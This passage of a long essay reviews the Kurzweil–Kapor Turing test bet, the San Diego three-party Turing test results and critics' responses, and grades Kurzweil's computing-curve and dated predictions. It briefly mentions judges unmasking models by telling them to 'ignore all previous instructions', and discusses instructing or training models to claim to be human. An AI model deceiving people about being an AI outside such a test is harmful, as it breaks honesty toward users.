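### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, the first serious claim that a machine had done so. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and, in five-minute conversations, convinced about a third of the judges that it was human. People around the world wrote to Kurzweil to congratulate him on winning the bet.

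Kurzweil refused to claim victory in the bet. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he objected that naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes, and that posing as a child with imperfect English effectively restricts the conversation. He also talked to the chatbot. When he asked how many marbles he would have if he added two to a bowl of two, it answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It kept asking where he lived after he had told it. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the Reading test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all" (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014).

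The university relied on Turing's prediction that machines would fool judges at least 30% of the time. Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”* that Turing never made this the condition for passing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* that, to pass, a machine would need the lifelong verbal ability of a real pen pal, which no series of five-minute chats could establish.

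In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted a period of premature claims that a machine had passed the Turing test, which knowledgeable people, probably including himself, would debunk. He thought a machine would actually pass long before almost everyone agreed that one had.

### Language models take the test

Much better evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego, who released their first results in 2025. Their full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Nearly 500 people took part in three experiments.

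In each game, a judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which one was human. This format is harder for the machine than a one-on-one conversation because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. In earlier tests of this kind, judges had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

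Some of the models got only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, with useful background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked each machine over the real person.

| | Students | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
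| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges can't tell the person from the machine, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. Judges who weren't trying would do the same, so Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Judges correctly rejected it in about three quarters of its games, so they were paying attention. With the persona, both modern models passed, meaning that judges were no better than chance at identifying the person.

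Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it was not really indistinguishable from a person. Someone who knew that rate could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than most people did. They suggest that the human participants might have done as well if they had also received GPT-4.5's instruction to play a slangy 19-year-old.

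Kapor expected a smart judge to expose the machine by asking about the most human parts of life. In half the games, judges asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences, but asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen think this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. The models had never had a body, real or virtual, though both Kapor and Kurzweil had thought having one was important.

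### Two hours instead of five minutes

Kapor could fairly reply that he had bet on a different test.

| | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, both at once | 2 hours |
| Candidates | 1 machine, 1 person | 1 machine, 3 people |
| Judges | Students and paid online workers | 3 people the committee chooses |
| Verdicts on one machine | 254 for GPT-4.5 with persona | 3 per trial |
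| Standard for passing | Judges do no better than chance | Fool 2 of 3 judges and match 2 of 3 foils |

The experiments had far more verdicts than the bet, so luck had much less effect on their results, but the bet gives judges two hours instead of five minutes. The typical five-minute conversation had only eight messages, and a machine can get through those with a few casual remarks. In two hours, it has to invent a life story and remember it, and the judge can come back to any detail.

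Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations to test the effect of time. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges took for the human in 59% of games. Judges picked LLaMa 56% of the time and ELIZA 17%, down from 65% and 27% among online workers in the shorter games. Critics would expect these drops, though LLaMa's is small enough to be chance. Jones and Bergen also found no sign that judges who exchanged more messages in the 15 minutes were more accurate.

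The result is encouraging for Kurzweil, but the bet's two-hour interviews are eight times as long. Jones and Bergen recommend tests that last an hour or more, with expert judges, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback. Practice could matter most, because if judges pick GPT-4.5 only because they don't expect a machine to act like a shy teenager who uses slang, they may stop being fooled after seeing it a few times. Students did better than online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. The bet's judges wouldn't have this advantage, since the human foils would be strangers to them.

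### Gullible judges and doubtful ones

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks a better test would still prove little. He responded to the 2025 results in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, arguing that fooling people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool "a trained judge for hours". He also argued that the test has always measured human gullibility rather than intelligence. Eugene Goostman got through conversations by changing the subject and making jokes, and the techniques behind it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI. Marcus thought the persona used in the 2025 test was a similar trick, and pointed out that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without it.

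ELIZA beat one model, GPT-4o, by 23% to 21%, a difference far too small to mean anything. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 36%, though Jones and Bergen could not show that it was reliably better than ELIZA in either group. Judges compared ELIZA only with people, never with a language model. Some chose it as the human because it was rude or sarcastic and they didn't think an AI would be, so its score doesn't show that they found it clever.

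Marcus is right that the persona made a big difference. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that each verdict compares the machine with a real person. A machine can fail for a superficial reason, such as using formal grammar, but to win it has to seem more human than that person. That is a good reply about conversation, but it doesn't show that the machine is intelligent in other ways. The ability of language models to do useful work, which people can see without a Turing test, is better evidence that they differ from Goostman.

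As an alternative, Marcus proposes a comprehension challenge, in which a machine watches a television programme it has never seen and answers questions about it. Bluffing would be much harder, and the machine wouldn't have to pretend to be a person.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that the question of whether language models have passed the Turing test makes no sense as it stands, because there are many Turing-like tests and no single Turing test. He thinks it is better to ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges.

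Rapaport distinguishes two types of judge. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation and either can't tell the machine from a person or doesn't care to. An incredulous judge is an expert who deliberately looks for the machine's weaknesses. He concludes that language models have passed with the general public but generally not with incredulous judges. He compares the test to a television cooking competition, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. Turing seems to have wanted ordinary judges, since he said in 1952 that members of the jury should not be experts on machines.

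In Rapaport's stricter test, the incredulous judge compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. Many real people would fail that comparison. The bet avoids this problem by using real people as foils, but its result will depend heavily on whether the committee chooses credulous or incredulous judges. Kurzweil and Kapor have one vote each, so the third member may well decide which kind of judge is chosen.

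Rapaport doesn't think the result matters much. People already rely on language models, and he thinks they should worry about whether what they are told is trustworthy, which passing or failing the test doesn't settle.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test mainly measures how humanlike a machine seems. In 1950 machines most obviously lacked intelligence, so Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and judges mostly explained their choices by the candidate's style or the flow of the conversation. This is a problem for Kurzweil's original claim that no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. GPT-4.5 passed the short version without being able to do everything a person can. Nobody has yet tested whether his claim holds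 for a two-hour version.

Other researchers are widening the test or giving it up. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures, associating words and estimating colours, and, as the title indicates, found AI getting closer to people. A group writing in *Science* in August 2026 would stop judging AI by how well it imitates people. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, they want to ask whether a system suits its role, whether it makes the people who work with it more capable, and how it affects society. Those are better questions for someone deciding whether to use an AI system, but answering them won't settle when machines reach the human level, which is what Kurzweil and his critics disagree about.

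### How a capable machine could fail

A machine can also fail the test by being too good, as Turing saw in 1950. In his sample conversation, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the machine waits about thirty seconds, then gives an answer that is wrong by 100. A correct answer given at once would have revealed that it was a machine. Language models have the same problem with general knowledge, since a candidate who can discuss Hungarian grammar, tax law and organic chemistry is obviously not a random member of the public. In the San Diego experiments, judges who chose a candidate as the human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

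Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, because defending an invented life story is harder than describing a real one. In *Ray Kurzweil Q&A* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that developers would need to "dumb down" an AI for it to pass a Turing test.

Honesty can also make a language model fail the Turing test, because without instructions to pretend, it would tell the judge that it was an AI. If a company trained its model never to deny this, the model would fail however intelligent it was. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen added that the models could appear human but were not as good at working out what that would take. Honesty matters less for the bet than for the test in general, because whoever enters a computer can choose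 a model with downloadable weights and train it to maintain a human identity.

So failing the test shows very little about a machine's intelligence. Turing also granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. He said this need not worry anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well anyway.

### Where the bet stands

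As of April 2026, the foundation's page on the bet listed no session and no winner. Neither man appears to have claimed that the San Diego results settle the bet, and the results can't settle it under the rules, because only a session that the committee runs counts. Kapor seems to have made no public comment on the bet since 2014. Kurzweil still predicts 2029, though he told Science Friday in 2024 that a machine would probably pass sooner. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026 that people "really won't be convinced in 2026" about AGI, which he defines more strictly than passing the test.

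Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil, though the latest figures are about a year old. By the end of October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and together they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, were less confident. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and a similar market listed on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* was at 52% that November. Metaculus (2022) also has a more general question about when an AI will first pass a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges. In October 2025 the median answer was 10 May 2029, with a likely range from November 2026 to October 2033.

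Even a perfect imitator would pass two of three trials only 59% of the time, so an 85% chance looks too high if the bet depends on one session. But Kurzweil can ask for earlier sessions if he raises the money, and with three sessions a perfect imitator would have a 93% chance of passing at least one. A machine that judges found more human than the foils, as they did with GPT-4.5 in short conversations, would do better.

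## How Kurzweil's growth curves and dated predictions have held up

The bet with Kapor may stay open until the end of 2029, but the dates of many of Kurzweil's older forecasts have already passed. Some forecasts extend curves, such as the price of computing, decades ahead. Others describe daily life in specific years, and most of these come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which covers 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

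### Choosing the points

Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta in 2000, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) later asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration, plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s to get a curve on which exploration soon winds down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way, and he thought their extrapolation was meaningless but no worse than Kurzweil's.

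Lanier also argued that real exponential trends often stop. He gave the example of dinosaurs, which probably grew faster and faster while they competed over size. Extending that trend as Kurzweil does would have predicted dinosaurs tall enough to touch the moon. In the 1960s *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free all Americans from work, and that each would get a comfortable income in the mail. Technology and productivity did keep growing exponentially, but people went on working. Lanier suggested several reasons, including population growth, rising inequality and the work ethic.

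Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from about 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because no choice of machines would make the growth disappear. But someone still has to choose which quantity to plot. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* complained that when Kurzweil talks about exponential growth in solar power, he always means the installed base and never watts per dollar. The answer also doesn't help with another of his slides, which put the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal forms about 500 million years ago) and modern inventions on a single curve, because nobody can look up the size of a milestone the way they can look up the price of a computer.

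### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chart of this kind near the beginning, and Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected the data for it. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains what he did. He gathered timelines of the most important events since the Big Bang, 302 events in all, and grouped them into 28 milestones. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that

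change = importance ÷ time until the next milestone.

This formula assigns ten times as much change to a milestone 50 years before the next one as to a milestone 500 years before the next one. Nobody measured the change separately, so the chart shows only that the events people put on such lists get closer together towards the present.

Modis acknowledged weaknesses in the data. One timeline had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. He also suspected that the pattern might be an illusion, because people remember recent events better. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years.

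He fitted two curves to the milestones. On the exponential curve, the next ones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later change would be infinite. That didn't happen, but Kurzweil had never predicted it. In a 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil explained that he was comparing the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past, not to a point of infinity.

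The other curve, which levels off, put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078 and the fastest change in the history of the universe in the 1990s. Modis inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe had about 15 billion years left. He kept to this view in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), where the curve is 50.1% complete in 1990. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts as the next milestone, it came 13 years late for the exponential curve and 11 years early for the one that levels off, but choosing it would be as subjective as choosing any of the other milestones.

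### Where does an S-curve level off?

Modis's general argument doesn't depend on the milestones. He holds that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. The usual equation is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. At the midpoint it is twice as high.

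Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to transform society. Modis estimated how much growth would remain at that point. In three examples (American oil production, Moore's law and world population), he placed the knee at 7% to 13% of the eventual ceiling. If these examples are typical, a technology at its knee has at most about a 14-fold increase left, far too little for a singularity.

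Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth has to end. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. He also expects each S-curve to give way to another. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms a large one, which levels off too.

Modis is surely right about this, but it is only useful to someone who knows where the ceiling is, and his own chapter shows how hard that is to find. When he fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900, it levelled off this century at around ten billion. When he used the last two thousand years instead, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, more than a hundred times higher. The 2025 paper similarly argues that belief in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as belief in exponentials.

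His shorter-range forecasts did badly. He wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would reach 33% elsewhere in ten years. He expected another wave of growth after a slow decade, but there was no slow decade. By the early 2020s about 90% of Americans and Europeans were online, along with well over half of everyone else. He expected the number of transistors in a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before Moore's law ended. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, about 18 times as many. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it was between 2% and 3% in most of the following years.

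### From the curve to AI

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not show that faster computers lead to human-level AI. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, attacked that inference in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Proulx (2007), summarising a reply by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, lists three of McDermott's objections: Kurzweil had not proved that an AI singularity was coming, people who managed to scan a brain into a computer still wouldn't understand human intelligence, and it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

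The first objection, that cheaper computing doesn't supply the software, is the most damaging to an argument based on growth curves. Allen and Greaves later made it too. Kurzweil relied on models of the brain for the software, and those have fallen far behind his schedule.

Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil was too confident and wanted him to give confidence intervals. But Goertzel thought human-level AI might be possible within a lifetime and didn't have to come from brain scans. He proposed, among other things, releasing talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where they would learn language from thousands of users. The parrots did not lead to human-level AI, but the idea that a machine could learn from huge numbers of people instead of from a brain scan was good, and language models do this with text.

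### What $1,000 bought

The curve that matters most for 2029 is the price-performance of computing, and Kurzweil's forecast for it is now easy to check. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes his 1999 book's prediction that a $1,000 device in 2019 would be "approximately equal to the computational ability of the human brain". Kurzweil put that ability at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

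The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) tested a more generous version of the prediction, with a price of about $6,000. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil gave the price as $4,000 in 1999 money. The blogger found that an iMac Pro, which cost at least $5,000, could do at most 11 trillion calculations a second, and called this about a thousand times too slow. The actual shortfall is about 1,800-fold.

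But the answer depends on what counts as a calculation. A chip can multiply two 8-bit numbers with far less circuitry than two 32-bit numbers, so it can do many more 8-bit multiplications per second. The results are less precise, which would ruin a weather simulation but often hardly affects a neural network. Kurzweil did not specify a number format. The table uses the advertised peak speeds of Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale in September 2020 for $699, scaled up in proportion to a price of $1,000.

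| Number format | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Shortfall against 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 470-fold |
| 16-bit floating point, specialised circuits | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 120-fold |
| 8-bit integer, specialised circuits | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 60-fold |

These figures make the forecast look better than it should in some ways, because they leave out the rest of the computer and assume a peak speed that the card rarely reaches. But adjusting for inflation since 1999 would shrink the gaps by about a third. The forecast failed in every format. It looks much better only if the brain needs far less computation than Kurzweil assumed. At 10¹⁴, the bottom of the range in his 2005 book, the forecast holds in both of the shorter formats.

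Kurzweil's own recent chart also shows that he missed his 2019 target. It puts computing at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in 2024, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is still 150 times below the target. Around 2001, he assumed that $1,000 bought about a millionth of a brain's computing power, or 2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second. Growth from that level to the 2024 figure amounts to 12.7 doublings in 23 years, or one every 22 months, rather than the one every year he had expected.

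Epoch AI estimates still slower growth. In 2022 it found that the 32-bit performance per dollar of graphics chips had been doubling about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the chips that machine-learning researchers used. In 2024 it estimated that the performance per dollar of AI hardware was improving by about 30% a year in any given number format, or doubling every 2.6 years. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic multiplies the speed by another ten or twelve, but developers can't repeat that gain many times because there are few bits left to remove.

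If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second between about 2038 and 2042. The hardware forecast is therefore about twenty years late.

### More money as well as cheaper chips

This delay has mattered much less than it might have, because the leading developers don't train their models on $1,000 machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Cheaper chips alone could explain that growth only if computation per dollar doubled about every five or six months.

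Most of the growth in computation came from higher spending. Epoch and its collaborators estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The next table combines these estimates, assuming that computation grew 4.5-fold a year. The estimates don't cover exactly the same years, so the result is rough.

| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years |
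|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 2.4× | 80× |
| Cheaper chips at a fixed number format | 1.3× | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 1.44× | 6× |
| Total | 4.5× | 1,800× |

"Everything else" is the total divided by the other two, and is probably mostly shorter number formats, specialised circuits and better use of the chips.

Kurzweil's law concerns how much computation a fixed sum buys, so it doesn't explain the biggest factor here, which is growth in spending. According to AI Impacts, he did predict in his 2005 book that the world's yearly spending on computation would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, or about 10% a year. But that forecast covered all computing, and he did not foresee that companies would increase their spending on a single AI model by 140% a year.

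Spending is also likely to level off sooner. A company that spends $100 million training one model and multiplies that amount by 2.4 every year would spend about $630 billion on one model after ten years. If progress in AI still depends on rapid growth in computation when spending levels off, progress will slow, even if chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate.

### Kurzweil marks his own work

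Kurzweil has also graded his predictions about daily life. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the 1999 book contained 108 predictions for that year and that 102 of them (94%) were correct or essentially correct. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), a longer review published that October, put the total at 147.

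| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The top two rows add up to 127 predictions, or 86%. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought fair because he had made his predictions by decade.

Kurzweil also accused his critics of selection bias. One had listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others. The complaint is reasonable, since anyone can make a forecaster look bad by choosing five failures out of 147 predictions.

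His defence of particular predictions is less persuasive. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also counted his prediction that displays would project images directly onto the eye, because a few such displays existed and, he pointed out, he hadn't said they would be common.

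John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, objected to this way of scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He began with a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. Rennie wrote that the prediction was false unless it meant only that many people would use smartphones and other small devices, in which case it had already come true when Kurzweil made it. BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002, and some of the audience probably had one in their pockets.

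Rennie thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. Admirers credit him with predicting in 1990 that the public would use computer networks for information and shopping. But the French government had been giving away terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil objected to "myopic" readings of his predictions while defending some of them on their exact wording.

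Kurzweil and Rennie agreed about the facts on at least one prediction. Kurzweil had written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. Rennie cited a forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil's review also includes a forecast of 6% by 2015, in a passage defending the prediction as true.

### Asking volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who graded Dreyfus's 1965 paper, wanted a score that came from neither Kurzweil nor his opponents. As *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* explains, he split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. Each got the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, and one volunteer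 rated all 172.

Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a prediction counted if it was true by 2011. He told the volunteers to read vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A prediction had to be clear enough for someone in 1999 to profit from believing it, but the volunteers were not to mark it down for being obvious.

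He published the results in January 2013 and repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements. This time 34 people took part, and 24 rated every statement. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic that followed. Those results came out in May 2020.

| | For 2009 | For 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 9 | 34 |
| Ratings | 531 | 3,078 |
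| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

For the 2009 predictions, the volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" 228 of 531 times (43%). *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, with 30% of ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. These volunteers could choose which statements to rate, so their result is less reliable. For the 2019 predictions, the share on the true side fell to about 24%.

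Neither exercise had a comparison group, so it is hard to say how good these scores are. Armstrong pointed out that Kurzweil's statements were often specific, so a random guesser would do much worse than 43%. But a sensible person guessing in 1999 would also have beaten a random guesser, and nobody knows by how much. One commenter suggested comparing Kurzweil with a self-described psychic who had published a book of dated predictions in 1998.

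### Three predictions

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would try to protect their privacy with "near-unbreakable encryption", but that privacy would still be a major political issue because databases would record almost every move they made. He was clearly right. By then more than a billion people were sending encrypted messages on WhatsApp, while their phones sent their locations to companies they had never heard of. The volunteers gave the prediction an average of 1.4, where 1 means true and 5 means false. Only his prediction that an underclass would still exist scored better.

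He also wrote that an "all-enveloping tactile environment", which would let people feel a virtual world all over their bodies, would be widely available and fully convincing in 2019. But the virtual-reality sets in shops that year had a headset and a pair of vibrating controllers. Every volunteer who rated this prediction called it false.

Whether Kurzweil was right that most portable computers in 2009 would have no keyboard depends on what counts as a portable computer. He counted the prediction as correct because music players, cameras, phones and games consoles are all portable computers, and most of them had no alphabetic keyboard. But he also quoted the rest of his prediction, which described devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, and this excludes music players. Among the phones that did all these things in 2009, the iPhone had no keyboard, but the BlackBerry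 and many others did. "Weakly false" seems right for 2009, though the prediction was plainly true a few years later, when touchscreens had taken over.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Kurzweil gave himself 86% for his 2009 predictions, while the volunteers gave him 43%. The keyboard example suggests that timing explains the difference, and timing does matter. Kurzweil says that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but an app that translated between Spanish and English came out that October. The prediction fails under a strict deadline and a requirement of common use, but it looks rather good if it is allowed a few extra years.

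But only 12 of his 147 predictions needed this sort of allowance. Without them, he would still have rated 78% "entirely correct", while the volunteers chose plain "true" only 27% of the time. Most of the gap must come from wording. Kurzweil tends to treat a technology as common if somebody sells it, while most readers would expect many people to be using it. The volunteers may also have been wrong about some facts, since few people know how manufacturers build image sensors.

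The score also depends on how an assessor divides up the text. The same chapter yielded 108 predictions in January 2010, 147 in October and 172 in Armstrong's version. One passage said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point for the statement about local roads. In other places a single mistake counts several times. All five of the 2019 statements that every assessor called false were about virtual reality or simulated presence. This doesn't explain the bad result for 2019, because counting the five as one would lower the share of false ratings only from about 50% to 48%.

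Other graders mostly agreed with the volunteers. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. It singles out Kurzweil's prediction that accelerating returns would have brought "continued economic expansion" by 2009, when the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

### What the record implies for 2029

Kurzweil's predictions did worse over twenty years than over ten, so his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 did not warrant much confidence. If his forecasts typically come true ten years late, human-level AI would arrive in 2039. If developments typically take twice as long as he predicts, it would arrive in 2059, sixty years after he made the prediction.

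A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had done much better on software. He had predicted that ordinary computer chips would be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and none were. But by then neural networks were in wide use, and speech recognition and translation apps worked well enough for everyday conversation. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 just by extrapolating from the speech and translation programs of the time.

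This helps Kurzweil's reputation but is a problem for his theory. Armstrong had concluded from the 2009 results that Kurzweil's model of exponential growth deserved more trust than his personal judgement. The 2019 results suggest the opposite, because the hardware was at least 60 times weaker than the model predicted, yet several of the abilities that were supposed to depend on it arrived on time. Those abilities may have needed less computing power than he thought, and companies were certainly willing to spend far more on it. Human-level AI could therefore still arrive by 2029, even though the growth curve on which he based that date was wrong.

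For the same reason, the 24% from the 2019 exercise should not be read as the chance that Kurzweil is right about 2029. That figure describes forecasts he made twenty years ahead, with only trends to go on. The deadline is now three years away, and anyone judging the forecast can look at what AI systems already do and how fast they are improving. That evidence barely existed in 1999, and it should count for much more than his average score on predictions about subjects such as jewellery and virtual reality.

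The record is a better guide to how Kurzweil will judge the result. He will probably count his 2029 prediction as a success by reading it generously. His forecast for 2045 has already changed, though the date has not. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people would multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI, a thousand times the figure in his 2025 MIT lecture. The bet with Kapor is harder to reinterpret because it has written rules and Kurzweil can't decide the result alone.

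## Which of the critics' gaps remain in today's systems

Kurzweil's critics mostly pointed to things that people do easily and programs could not do at all, such as telling a playpen from a writing pen. AI systems now do most of these things, so the sceptics of 2025 and 2026 point more to how often the systems fail and how little they learn after training.

### Ambiguity and everyday inference

Language models correctly translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. But the sentence is no longer much of a test, because it is so famous that a model may have learned the answer from its training text.

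Winograd schemas are better evidence. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test and named them after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Each is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In Winograd's own example, the city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The grammar is the same both times, so the reader has to know what councillors and demonstrators usually want. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have scored about 45%. By 2019 neural networks were scoring around 90%. Marcus later co-wrote a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, though he did not conclude that machines had common sense.

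Everyday inference is harder to settle, because a question stops being a good test once it becomes well known. In February 2026 people passed around a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car, and lives fifty metres from the car wash, should walk or drive there. Several leading models recommended walking because it was so close, overlooking the fact that the car had to get there too. This resembles the mistake of the program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. But Lenat could say exactly which facts his program lacked, while the models that failed this question could have explained what happens at a car wash and didn't apply that knowledge.

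Marcus's comprehension challenge, which uses a new television programme, would be harder to prepare for. In 2025 Marcus estimated that running it properly would cost $25 million to $50 million. This was partly because fans post analyses within hours of a broadcast, so the questions would need constant replacement. He was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance, but nobody had fully run the test, so this remained a guess.

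### One model for many fields

The leading systems no longer have the narrowness that Allen and Greaves criticized in 2011, when they complained that a chess program could do nothing but play chess. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology, chip design, finance and materials science. A language model attempts all eleven fields with the same weights, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game.

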